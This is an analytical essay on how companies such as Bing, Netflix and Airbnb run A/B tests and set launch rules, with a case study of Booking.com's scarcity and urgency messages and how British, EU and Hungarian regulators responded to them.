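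In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compare launch rules at Netflix by estimating what each would have achieved in past tests. They judge the rules by a "north star" metric, the long-term result that the company wants, such as subscribers staying. They split the users of each test into several parts, apply the rule to all parts but one, and measure the winner's effect on the north star in the part they left out. They repeat this, leaving out each part once. If they instead picked the winners and added up their effects using the same users, the results would favor rules that pick versions that did well by chance, and including more past tests wouldn't remove this bias.

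Using 123 past tests, they estimated that a new rule would have increased the total gain in the north star by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule. This is a more direct check than Bing's labels because it measures what the company gains from a rule. But it only works if the old tests recorded the north star. Like Bing's yearly target, the total also assumes that the effects of separate launches can be added together.

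### Who sets the weights

A company can use past tests to estimate how a fall in sessions affects later revenue, but the data can't determine how much annoyance to users is acceptable in return for that revenue. In the invented example above, a weight of 5 means the company will accept a 1% fall in sessions for anything more than a 5% rise in revenue, and someone has to choose that weight. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) describes launch checks for an ad auction. One of its guardrails counts a conversion, such as a purchase after a click, as worth ten clicks, a weight that someone also had to choose.

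Kohavi and Thomke say that senior executives and data analysts should agree on the OEC, often after long debate, and adjust it every year. Bing chose to minimize queries per session and maximize the number of sessions. Spotify's system lets a company make some guardrails compulsory for everyone while each team chooses its own success metrics. Teams can then pick goals they understand, but they also decide what counts as success.

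Other systems leave more of the final decision to people. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that improve a recommender system. Each part of the business, such as live streaming or advertising, has its own metrics and limits. If a change breaks a limit, the system passes it to a human reviewer, who may still approve it. This saves some good changes that oversensitive limits would have blocked, but how strictly the limits are enforced then depends on the reviewer.

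In all these cases, employees make the choice. Users influence it only indirectly, through the behavior the company records and the studies and feedback it collects.

### What passes every guardrail

A company can set limits only on harms that it measures. By the 30-second definition, a search is successful even if the user spends two minutes reading a false medical claim. A ranking change that sent more people to such pages might raise the success metric, and it might also raise sessions per user if those people came back to read more. A two-week test can also miss a harm that takes months to appear.

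Averages can hide harm to a small group. Kohavi and Thomke describe a Microsoft experiment in which a bug prevented Internet Explorer 7 users from clicking on Bing's results. The change did well with everyone else, but the harm to this group made the overall result negative. If the group had been smaller, the harm might have gone unnoticed. If 1% of users made 10% fewer visits, average sessions per user would fall by only about 0.1%. Companies can reduce this problem by checking groups or periods separately. For example, the ad auction in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* has a guardrail that requires a new policy to keep at least 98% of the usual number of ad displays on its worst day.

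Small losses can also add up, as the increases in the shop's loading time did. The risk is greatest with changes that companies don't expect to improve any metric, such as moving code to a new system. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, say that most experimentation platforms approve such a change if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. This makes approval easier when there is less data, since a small test has a wide interval. They propose to calculate the expected loss instead, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. For an estimated effect m with standard error s,

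expected loss = s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. In their study of past decisions, they set a limit of 1% for blocking a change and 0.3% for sending it to review. Two invented code changes show how much the choice of rule matters:

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 0.08 points |
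| 95% confidence interval | −4.4% to +3.4% | −0.36% to −0.04% |
| Decision if the interval must contain zero | Launch | Block |
| Expected loss | 1.07% | 0.20% |
| Decision by expected loss | Block | Launch |

The second rule is more sensible, because the small test leaves open a loss of over 4%, but there is little evidence that it works in practice. Alcain and colleagues compared it with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, 14 launches and three blocks, and chose the 1% limit to match those decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn and predicted the committee's decision on it from the others, they got all 14 launches and two of the three blocks right. A simpler rule, which blocks a change if the probability of harm exceeds 80%, did equally well.

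Even a good limit on the loss from each launch doesn't limit the total loss, and teams may add to it by revising and retesting a change until one version passes by luck. Alcain and colleagues suggest correcting for such luck by using the company's past experiments to adjust each estimate. This would make the estimated losses more accurate but wouldn't limit their total.

Bing found a partial solution for loading time. Its engineers deliberately slowed the site for some users and found that each 100 milliseconds changed revenue by 0.6%, or about $18 million a year at the time. A feature that added 5 milliseconds would therefore cost about 0.03% of revenue, far too little for an ordinary revenue test to detect, but 20 such features would cost $18 million. Bing held back any feature that slowed the site by more than a few milliseconds until the team had made up the time in that feature or elsewhere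 in the system. Slowdowns below that threshold could still add up. The method also requires a loss that engineers can measure precisely and offset elsewhere, so it doesn't work for a user's annoyance at an extra ad.

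## Microsoft, Airbnb and others: how often product ideas succeed

Most changes that are tested against a launch rule fail it. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected success rates that range from 33% for Microsoft as a whole to 8% for search at Airbnb. They count a change as successful if the organization believes it truly improved the OEC. But they took most of the figures from earlier publications, which may have defined success differently, and treat them as rough estimates.

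The Microsoft and Bing figures come from papers by Microsoft's own experimenters, and those for Google Ads, Booking.com and Netflix come from books by Jim Manzi, Stefan Thomke and Mike Moran. The table also includes two ratios based on launches. *Characterizing Experimentation in Continuous Deployment* (Kevic, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) reports how many of 21,220 Bing experiments had code that eventually reached all users. The ratio for Google Search divides the launches Google reported for 2023 by its live experiments.

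| Product | Rate | Origin | What counted as success | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft overall | 33% | Microsoft paper, 2009 | The change improved the metric it was meant to improve | Rounded average of test results |
| Bing | 15% | Microsoft paper, 2014 | The change improved the OEC | Middle of an estimated 10–20% |
| Bing | 33.4% | Kevic and colleagues, 2017 | The code eventually reached all users | Count |
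| Google Ads | 10% | Manzi's book, 2012 | The test led to a business change | Second-hand statement |
| Google Search | 28% | Google, 2023 | Launches per live experiment | Calculated from counts |
| Booking.com | 10% | Thomke's book, 2020 | The test found an improvement | Second-hand statement |
| Netflix | 10% | Moran's book, 2007 | Netflix did not consider the idea wrong | Second-hand statement |
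| Airbnb search | 8% | Kohavi, 2022 | The change improved the OEC | Recollection, published with Airbnb's permission |

The second-hand figures are probably closer to recollections than to measurements. Kohavi worked at Airbnb, and his 8% fits numbers in *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised conversion by 6% in total, with an average gain of 0.3% per success. That implies about 20 successes, or 8% of 250.

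### Why the rates differ

The two Bing figures differ partly because they measure different things. Kevic and colleagues found that an experiment took 42 days on average, including several runs of one or two weeks, often because the team had found a problem, fixed it and tested again. An idea that fails twice and wins on the third attempt is one success out of one if we count ideas, but one out of three if we count tests. Kohavi and Chen note that people often use "idea" and "experiment" interchangeably. Bing also launches some changes without expecting a gain, which raises the launch ratio but not the success rate.

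The age of a product also affects how often ideas succeed. Engineers at Bing had already made many of the easy improvements, while teams on some of the Microsoft products behind the 33% figure had barely begun to test. In a post about its experiments, Twitter described a gain of a few percent in a core metric as an exceptional success, because it is hard to move the metrics of a mature product by much.

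A stricter or noisier metric lowers the success rate even if the ideas are equally good. According to *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), many experiments fail to move a company's main metric partly because the metric isn't sensitive enough. An early draft of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports average standard errors at Bing of 0.029% for the share of searches that succeed and 0.158% for one measure of long-run engagement. A true gain of 0.1% would be more than three standard errors on the first metric but well under one on the second.

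Small tests also lower the win rate, because they have less power to detect good ideas. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 ideas are good. Tests with 80% power would detect 16 of them, and about two useless changes would also appear successful by chance, so the win rate would be 18%. With 20% power, the tests would detect only four good ideas, and the win rate would fall to 6%.

The success rate also depends on which ideas a company tests. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* reports that features a competitor has tested and shipped succeed more often at Bing than Bing's own new ideas. When tests take less effort, teams also test less promising ideas, which lowers the rate. A team that tests only its 20 most promising ideas might get six successes, a rate of 30%. If it then tests another 180 and 18 succeed, its overall rate drops to 12%, although it has four times as many improvements.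 A low success rate can therefore be a sign that a company tests nearly all its ideas.

### Can anyone predict the winners?

A low success rate doesn't by itself prove that a product team has poor judgment, though it is often taken as proof. An engineer who gives each of ten ideas a 10% chance of success, and sees one succeed, has predicted well. A team with a success rate of 8% can still have useful ideas. Almost all random changes to a search page would make it worse, and Airbnb's 20 successes together raised conversion by 6%.

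To measure foresight, researchers have to collect forecasts before the results are known. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues did this for a single change, rounding square buttons. A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* had reported that rounded shapes increased clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits to a website. In December 2024, before any new results were available, the team asked people with testing experience to predict the effect. The team showed them a link to the article, so they could read about the 55% increase.

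Of the 87 respondents who had worked on more than ten tests, about half predicted an effect between −0.5% and +0.5%. The median forecast was 0.1%, the average 0.87% and the highest 8.2%. The team then tested the change on the website of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and on two Norwegian shopping sites. Each test had between 1.9 and 2.9 million users. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

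The practitioners were much closer than the published study. But they chose to answer an online poll, and Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues use their forecasts only to decide how large a test should be. The size of the effect was also fairly easy to predict, because almost every change to a mature website has an effect close to zero, so anyone who always predicts zero will be nearly right. Always predicting zero would not help a manager choose which 20 of 200 proposals to test.

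There is less evidence on this harder task. Azevedo and colleagues say that Bing's engineers had learned from earlier tests that they could hardly predict which ideas would work, and so came to regard proposals as roughly equal. Bing still screened ideas before testing them, and the draft estimates that it would run 20% more tests without this screening. The ad-headline idea, which managers had ranked low, shows that screening can miss a very valuable change, but people remember it because it was so unusual. A fair check would be to test a random sample of the rejected ideas and compare their success rate with that of the ideas that passed.

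### How many declared wins are false

When few ideas are good, a large share of the wins are false positives. If 1,000 ideas succeeded at Airbnb's rate of 8% and the other 92% had no effect at all, tests with 80% power would detect 64 of the 80 good ideas. At the usual 5% threshold, 2.5% of the 920 useless ideas would also show a significant gain, adding 23 false wins. Of the 87 wins, about 26% would therefore be false.

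In general, if π is the share of ideas with no benefit, α/2 the chance that one of them wins by luck, and 1 − β the power,

false-positive risk = (α/2)π / [(α/2)π + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that 5.9% of wins are false at Microsoft's success rate of 33%, and 22% at a success rate of 10%. Statistical power matters as much as the quality of the ideas. If Airbnb's tests had only 20% power, they would detect 16 good ideas and produce the same 23 false wins, so 59% of the wins would be false.

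The most suspicious result in the paper comes from a site that publishes test results as examples for marketers. A new landing page converted 12 of 75 visitors and the old one converted 3 of 82, so the site reported a gain of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. A test this small has about 3% power to detect a 10% gain, which would already be large. Even if a third of such ideas were good, there would be a 63% chance that this win was a false positive.

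These calculations depend on an assumed success rate, which a company can only estimate. If 8% were the share of tests that won rather than the share of ideas that are truly good, the true rate would be about 7%, because some wins are luck. The calculations also simplify by assuming that all other ideas have no effect. Some are harmful, and a harmful change is less likely than a useless one to win by chance.

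*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2021) estimated, from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform, that 18% to 25% of the effects significant at the 5% level were not real. About 70% of all the effects were truly zero, which explained the false results better than low power did. The 18–25% estimate is similar in size to the 26%, but it isn't quite the same quantity because it includes significant losses as well as gains.

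Airbnb's search team used a stricter threshold. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Kohavi says the team required a p-value below 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. In the example above, the stricter threshold alone would reduce the share of false wins from 26% to about 9%, but tests of the same size would detect only 59% of the good ideas instead of 80%. Repeating the borderline tests recovers some of the missed ideas but takes more time. Kohavi and Chen propose a related method that extends only selected experiments, so it adds little to the average running time.

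### Why winning estimates are too high

Picking winners exaggerates even the true gains, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse.

The size of the exaggeration is easy to work out if the true effects are known. Suppose a change has a true effect a, its test has a standard error s, and the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds 1.96s. On average, the test then adds

s φ(1.96 − a/s)

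too much to the company's total of measured gains, where φ is again the density of the standard normal distribution. (Tests that don't lead to a launch add nothing.)

If each good idea among the 1,000 raises conversion by 0.3%, a power of 80% implies a standard error of about 0.107%. The 64 good ideas that the company launches have a true total effect of 64 × 0.3% = 19.2%. The formula gives an excess of 2.4 points from the 80 good ideas and 5.8 points from the 920 useless ones, so the measured total is about 27.4%. The company would overestimate its progress by more than 40%, mostly because of the 23 false wins.

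Nobody knows the true effects, so a company has to estimate the excess from the test results. In 2018, Lee and Shen published a correction for Airbnb that subtracts the estimated excess from the total gain of the launched features. A company can check the correction with a holdout. Airbnb search's 6% gain equals about 20 successes at 0.3% each, and a total made by adding up test results would need either the correction or a holdout.

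Companies can also correct each estimate separately. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, show how to use the results of many past experiments for this. In the simplest version, the true effects of a company's ideas follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation τ. The best estimate for a new test is then

best estimate = w × measured effect + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

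Suppose past tests suggest an average effect of −0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.2%. If a test with a standard error of 0.1% measures a gain of 0.3%, then w is 0.8 and the best estimate is 0.23%. If a test with a sixteenth as many users measures the same gain, its standard error is 0.4%, w falls to 0.2, and the best estimate is only 0.02%.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) examines how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas. The answer depends on how much of the total gain comes from rare, very large successes, whose probability a bell curve may badly underestimate.

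The 2018 draft used about 1,500 Bing experiments, with an average of 19 million users each. Half of the measured effects on the share of successful searches lay within a range only 0.036 percentage points wide. The largest was a gain of 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations from the average. According to the draft, a 1% gain in this metric is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a bell curve, doubling an effect from two to four standard deviations above the average makes it about 700 times rarer. The estimated distribution at Bing had such fat tails that doubling an already large effect made it only about 2.2 times rarer. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the later version's finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

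A small test is enough to find an exceptional idea. If Bing cut an average test to a tenth of its users, the standard error would rise from 0.029% to about 0.09%. A gain of 1% would still be 11 standard errors from zero. A gain of 0.05% would be too small to distinguish from noise, but Bing could test nine more ideas on the remaining users, and any of them might be exceptional. When the distribution of gains has thin tails, nearly all the value comes from modest gains. A very small test can't detect these, so it rarely changes the company's decision and is worth almost nothing.

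Azevedo and colleagues favor small tests of many ideas when the tail coefficient is below 3 and large tests when it is above 3. With a coefficient of α, the chance of an effect larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x to the power −α. They estimated a coefficient of 1.15 for successful searches, so they recommend smaller tests of more ideas. But their estimates for Bing's two long-run engagement metrics were about 4, which favors large tests. This limits the recommendation because, according to the draft, engineers consider the long-run metrics more important, even though they usually have to decide by the short-run ones.

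The model also assumes that a company has more ideas as good as those it already tests, that the gains add up, and that one metric measures them. Making tests smaller does more harm at a company that uses guardrail metrics, because with a tenth of the users, each guardrail's confidence interval is about three times as wide and a harmful change is harder to catch. Extreme results also need checking, since a bug at Bing once raised revenue by 30%. Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments with signs of faulty data, but a few remaining faults among the largest effects could still make the tails look fatter than they are.

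### How strict the launch threshold should be

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues applied the same framework to Netflix in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), using bell curves estimated from its past tests. If a company wants the largest total gain and launching is free, it should launch every change whose best estimated effect is above zero. In the example with an average effect of −0.05%, this means launching any change that shows a gain above 0.0125% in a test with a standard error of 0.1%. The one-sided p-value at that threshold is 0.45, meaning a change with no effect would produce a result at least this favorable 45% of the time.

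Suppose a change has a measured gain of 0.1% and a one-sided p-value of 0.16, so a company following the usual rule would drop it. The best estimate of its true gain is 0.07%, with a 22% chance that it does harm. If a company launches many such changes, about one in five will do harm, but the company will gain on average.

For one Netflix program with 5 million users per test, the best threshold was likewise closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In simulations with similar effects, the 0.05 rule lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gain, depending on the number of ideas and users. Sudijono and colleagues also found that Netflix should run far more tests with fewer users in each, even without fat tails. Very small tests are worthless if effects follow a bell curve, but with 250 million users, Netflix could shrink its tests a great deal before reaching that point. It would gain more from additional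 ideas of the same quality than from additional users. AI agents that propose changes, covered in a later section, might supply those ideas. More varied ideas would also help, because a company can drop the bad ones and keep the good.

The usual threshold makes more sense once launching has a cost. For this program, a one-sided threshold of 0.05 would be right if each launch cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if Netflix gave a loss about 60 times as much weight as a gain of the same size. The first condition is realistic for some ideas, but the second seems extreme for an ordinary change to a website.

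Another defense is that teams often modify a failed feature and test it again, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), a study of tests at eBay, also arrived at a threshold of 0.45 for a single test. Dividing 0.45 by the number of attempts gives 0.05 for a feature tested nine times, which would be strict enough for 99% of the features at eBay.

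Airbnb's search team lowered its p-value threshold to 0.01, while the Netflix analysis would raise it towards 0.5. The difference depends mostly on how much harm a useless change does. In the Netflix model, a change with no effect on the metric doesn't change the total, so launching it does no harm unless the launch itself takes substantial resources. In a real product, its code stays in the baseline for every later test, and Sudijono and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from this growing complexity is hard to measure. With a threshold of 0.45, almost half of the changes that do nothing for the main metric would also pass, and some of them could do harm that the metric doesn't capture.

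## Booking.com: decentralized testing and urgency messages

Regulators sometimes act on harm that a metric doesn't capture. Between 2017 and 2024, authorities in Britain, the European Union and Hungary took action over messages on Booking.com that hurried customers, such as claims that dozens of other people were looking at the same hotel. Booking.com, a travel site based in Amsterdam, earns commission on the rooms it sells. It let its employees test almost anything, and at least one former employee has blamed the messages on years of experiments.

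### Who could start, stop and launch a test

*Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) describes a system in which people in every department ran tests, with more than a thousand running at any time. The tests covered the website, the apps, the tools that hotels use and the customer-service phone lines. Employees tested every change, from complete redesigns to bug fixes, and didn't have to wait for a product manager to choose their idea. Only about one test in ten showed an improvement, but at that rate the company's 25,000 tests a year would still produce about 2,500 declared improvements.

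Booking.com kept an archive of every test since its first. For each test, employees could look up the hypothesis, the results as the test's owners had seen them, the later attempts and the final decision. Teams used the archive to revive failed ideas in a new form and to copy successes from other parts of the product. Finding out what the company had learned about a subject, such as how to explain cancellation policies, was harder because it depended on employees labelling their tests consistently.

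Before a test, its owners had to state which behavior they wanted to change and which metrics would show it. *Experimentation @Booking.com* (Lentze, 2018), a set of slides by one of the company's product owners, gives a template for this. The employee fills in the evidence behind the idea, the change, the users who will see it, and the metric that should move. On the last line, the employee explains why the change will be good for customers, partners and the business. The template requires a measurement only of the predicted effect, not of the benefit to customers.

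The owners of a test also decided whether to launch the change. The company encouraged their colleagues to review successful tests, but Lopez Kaufman and colleagues mention no committee like the one that reviews changes at Google Search, and they name no single OEC. Anyone could create a metric. For every test, the system calculated the most general metrics, such as whether a visitor books and how much commission a booking earns. Lentze's slides quote a stock analyst who credited testing with helping Booking.com reach conversion rates two to three times the industry average. Conversion was therefore probably the most important metric, although neither document gives a launch rule.

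Any employee could stop a harmful test, including another team's. Monitoring software showed within a minute how each test was affecting the business and the computer systems. The company chose to leave the decision to people rather than automate it, partly because some tests exist to learn about customers and might reasonably lose a few bookings.

Booking.com later made an exception for severe faults. In *How we use online controlled experiments at Booking.com to release new features*, Iskra and Vermeer describe a "circuit breaker" that watches each new feature for its first three minutes. It checks for errors about four times a second and uses a very strict threshold, since so many checks would otherwise produce false alarms. It once stopped a release within a second, after 47% of the users who reached the new code had run into errors.

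These safeguards work well against a broken booking button, but they offer little protection from a message that makes people anxious and leads more of them to book, because the monitoring software counts the extra bookings as a success.

### What the messages counted

Scarcity messages tell customers that little is left, and urgency messages tell them that time is short. Many sites add social proof, information about what other people are doing. The Hungarian Competition Authority (GVH) recorded examples on Booking.com, including "32 more people are also watching" and "Highly sought after! Booked 17 times in the last 24 hours".

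The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined how several hotel sites produced messages like these. It published its conclusions in 2019 in *Principles for businesses offering online accommodation booking services* and suggested better wordings in a short guide, *Being transparent with your customers*. Not every site used every practice, so the table describes the industry rather than Booking.com in particular.

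| Message | What the site may have counted | What a customer may conclude | What the CMA asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X people are viewing this property right now" | Visitors to the hotel's page, including those who wanted other dates or rooms | Many people want the same room on the same nights | Add "in the last 30 minutes for different dates" if that is the case |
| "X rooms left" | Rooms that the hotel offered through this site, sometimes of one type only | The hotel is almost full | Add "at this price on this site" |
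| "Destination Y is X% booked" | Hotels available to this site | The whole town is almost full | Add "on this site" |
| "Deal of the Day", with a countdown | Time until the stated end of the offer, even if the price stayed the same afterwards | The price is about to rise | Show a deadline only if the price really ends then |
| A sold-out hotel among the results | Nothing; some sites put these hotels in fixed positions | Suitable hotels are selling fast | Show the hotel where it would normally rank, or after the available ones |

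The first three messages can mislead even if their numbers are correct. Suppose 32 people have looked at a hotel in the last half hour, each for a two-night stay within the next 180 days. If their dates are spread evenly, each person has a 3 in 180 chance of wanting at least one of your two nights, because their stay would have to begin on the day yours begins, the day before or the day after. On average, only about 0.5 of the 32 people would be competing with you (32 × 3/180). The number would be higher for a summer weekend and lower for a Tuesday in November.

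The number of rooms left can be even further from what people imagine. If a hotel with 100 free rooms offers five of them through a site and four sell, the site can correctly report that it has one room left, while the hotel has 96. Similarly, if a site lists 40 of a town's 100 hotels and 36 of those 40 are full, it can call the town 90% booked. If only 24 of the other 60 are full, 60% of the town's hotels are full.

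### Do the messages raise bookings?

The accounts of Booking.com's testing system give no results for urgency messages, so the evidence must come from other sources. The largest collection of tests is in *What works in e-commerce*, by Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017) of Qubit, a company that sold website personalization software. They combined more than 6,700 experiments, mostly from retail and travel sites, and found that cosmetic changes affected revenue far less than changes based on psychology. MarketingCharts' *E-Commerce User Journey Analysis Reveals Highest Performing Personalization Techniques* lists the average gains in revenue per visitor as 2.9% for scarcity, 2.3% for social proof and 1.5% for urgency.

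These gains are large, since successful changes usually improve a key metric by 0.1% to 2%. The figures come from Qubit, a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that personalization works, though the accounting firm PwC checked its methods. The averages also cover only clients that chose to try the messages, and a site that already has a dozen such messages would probably gain less from another.

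Academic studies also find positive effects, but not for every type of product. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined research on how scarcity affects people's intention to buy. According to *Do countdown timers work*, a summary by the web agency Clean Commit, it covered 416 effects from 131 studies, and time limits raised the intention to buy by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who saw a time limit would have a stronger intention to buy than about 63% of those who didn't. The effect was 0.63 standard deviations for purchases that people think about carefully, which might include a holiday, and almost zero for purely practical products. People can say they intend to buy something without spending any money, so the effects on real purchases may be smaller.

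*Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* suggests that time-limited offers may work less well online than in physical shops, because they make shoppers suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. This is hard to reconcile with Qubit's 1.5% gain for urgency, though urgency had the smallest effect of Qubit's three techniques.

There is less evidence on whether customers regret what they buy. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* reports that signals of low stock increased sales and profit, especially for heavily discounted products near the end of their season. It also proposes choosing when to show them to raise sales without a jump in returns, which implies that some hurried buyers change their minds. The nearest equivalent for a hotel site is a cancellation, which Booking.com records, so it could have checked whether urgency messages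 led to more cancellations. That data would not include customers who regretted a non-refundable booking, or who kept their booking and never learned that there had been plenty of rooms.

### How far the tests produced the messages

*A legacy of persuasion*, a portfolio page by a senior copywriter who in 2017 joined a team working on these messages, is the most direct account from inside the company. It reports that years of experiments had left the site with hundreds of uncoordinated scarcity and urgency messages, and that a team could show a message worked using short-term conversion alone. The phrase "In high demand" alone had over 250 versions in the code, each with up to 45 translations.

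People write portfolios to impress employers, and this one isn't reliable on every point. It says that Booking.com risked being sued for 10% of its revenue, but UK consumer law gained penalties of that size only years later. The writer also arrived after most of the messages were in place. Still, the account fits what Lopez Kaufman and colleagues wrote in the same year, when every change went through a test and the owners of the test decided what to launch. It is likely that tests kept most of these messages on the site. There is much less evidence that tests led anyone to think of them. Shops advertised limited offers long before the web, and employees wrote each message knowing what it was meant to do. (The comparison of cases near the end of this report takes up whether the result counts as undesigned.)

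The testing system also made coordination harder. Booking.com deliberately prevented a feature's code from checking which experiments a visitor was in, because a result that depended on other tests would be a poor guide to the effect after launch. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that a team testing "Only 2 rooms left" couldn't hide that message from visitors who were already seeing a warning from another team's test. Lentze advised employees to test "atomically", one small change at a time, so no single test would show whether a page had too many messages.

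The copywriter says that the team replaced messages with centrally managed ones or removed them, and that over half of all persuasion messages disappeared "without business impact". That is surprising if most had won a test, though luck explains some of it, since roughly a fifth of wins are false positives at a success rate of one in ten.

Another possible explanation is that the messages' effects overlapped. Suppose either of two messages raises bookings by 2% on its own, and both together raise them by 2.2%. If two teams test them at the same time, each on an independently chosen half of users, each test shows a gain of about 1.1%, the average of 2% where the other message is absent and 0.2% where it is present. After both teams launch their messages, removing either one lowers bookings by only about 0.2%.

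Customers might also have learned to ignore the warnings, or the new central messages might have replaced the effect of the old ones. The page gives no figures, so "without business impact" may mean only that no test found a significant loss. A comparison with a holdout group that saw no urgency messages would have measured their combined effect.

### What the regulators found and required

According to the timetable in the CMA's *Online hotel booking*, the British investigation began in October 2017. It covered pressure selling, misleading discounts, hidden charges and how commission affected the order of search results. The CMA opened enforcement cases against several sites in June 2018. CMS's *CMA secures commitments from holiday booking sites on sales practices* explains that Booking.com, Agoda, Expedia, Hotels.com, ebookers and trivago formally committed to change in February 2019, and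 that in return the CMA didn't take them to the High Court.

No court heard the case, so the sites were never found to have broken the law. The CMA said so in its announcement and added that their commitments were not an admission that they had, but its chairman called the practices "wholly unacceptable". The sites agreed not to give a false impression of a hotel's popularity or availability, and not to list sold-out hotels in the results to put pressure on people. In September 2019 the CMA reported that all six sites had made the changes, and another 25 had signed up to its principles.

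EU consumer authorities acted together, led by the Dutch regulator ACM. In December 2019 Booking.com committed to making changes across the EU by 16 June 2020. According to EUbusiness, a message such as "last room available!" had to make clear that it referred only to Booking.com, and the site could no longer present an offer as time-limited if the same price would still be available afterwards. Expedia made similar commitments a year later. In *Booking and Expedia inform consumers more clearly about their offers*, ACM announced that both companies had implemented the changes and that there would be "no more suggestions of artificial scarcity".

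Hungary's competition authority, GVH, went further in April 2020. It found that Booking.com had broken the law, banned the practices and imposed a fine of 2.5 billion forints, which Portfolio's *Hungary slaps record fine of EUR 7 million on Booking.com* (2020) described as a record. The fine also covered misleading advertisements for free cancellation and the uneven display of a Hungarian payment card, so its size doesn't show how serious GVH considered the urgency messages alone.

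The CMA mainly objected to messages that left out something customers needed to know, and a site could often fix these by adding a few words. GVH objected to the pressure itself, finding that eye-catching messages at every stage of search and booking made customers afraid of missing out, which distorted their decisions. It relied on a consumer survey and behavioral economics, and its announcement mentions no experiments from Booking.com. A correct, carefully qualified message might satisfy the CMA but still be a problem in Hungary if the site repeated it on every page.

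### The company's defense

Booking.com said it was disappointed by the Hungarian decision. Hospitality Investor's *Hungary fines Booking* quotes the company saying that everything on its website, including information about availability and popularity, "is intended to help customers". Booking.com also told Reuters that customer data and feedback showed the information was "extremely helpful for travellers", according to Competition Policy International's *Booking.com Fined By Hungary Watchdog*.

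This is a reasonable defense of some messages, because a family that needs the last large room in a small town is better off knowing that it is the last. The company's tests also produced improvements that didn't pressure customers. For example, Irrational Labs' *4 Product Testing Results from Booking.com's Experimentation Machine* reports that photographs of a hostel's social spaces did better than photographs of its bunk beds.

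A rise in bookings can't show that a message helped customers, because bookings rise both when a message informs people and when it frightens them. A more useful test would compare "32 people are looking at this hotel" with the same message plus "for different dates". The fuller version should produce at least as many bookings if customers value the information, but most of the gain should disappear if they book because they misunderstand the message. The company could also compare cancellations, complaints and later bookings in the two groups.

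If over half of the messages really did disappear at no cost, customers apparently managed just as well without them, which weakens the company's defense of them. It also suggests that by 2017 the company was annoying customers and attracting regulators for very little extra revenue.

### The law in late 2026

In April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations behind the CMA's hotel cases. The CMA can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, where previously it had to go to court. The act keeps the ban on falsely claiming that an offer will be available for only a very limited time.

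In the EU, most urgency messages still fall under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The newer Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, a practice often called a dark pattern. AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* gives the example of a false claim that only one item is left. However, the prohibition doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive covers, so it adds little in cases like Booking.com's.

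On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its list of practices that are always illegal would include fake claims such as "Only 1 left" and "5 other customers are interested in this!". Travel companies would have to comply, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and Deutschlandfunk's *Abo-Fallen, versteckte Influencer-Werbung, In-Game-Käufe* (2026) reports that the act might not enter into force until 2029. The rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

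The new list concerns false claims, so it wouldn't automatically cover a site that truthfully says it has one room left while the hotel has 95 more. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarizes the proposal's general rule for such cases, under which even accurate information is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

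A controlled experiment measures part of this directly. Suppose a scarcity message raises a site's conversion rate by 2.9%, from 5% to 5.145%. For every million visitors who see it, at least 1,450 make a purchase they would not otherwise have made during the test. The number may be higher, because the message may also put some people off buying. An authority would still have to show that the message deceived people, since legal changes such as better photographs increase sales too. But a company that launched the message because of the test could hardly argue that it had no effect on customers' decisions.

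### Whether the target changed

The British and European commitments restrict what hotel sites may tell customers, but not the metrics the sites use to choose between permitted messages. The CMA came closest with a principle that sites should design statements about popularity to inform people and not to create an artificial impression of scarcity. A site can follow this principle when it writes ten honest messages, then test all ten and keep the one that sells the most rooms.

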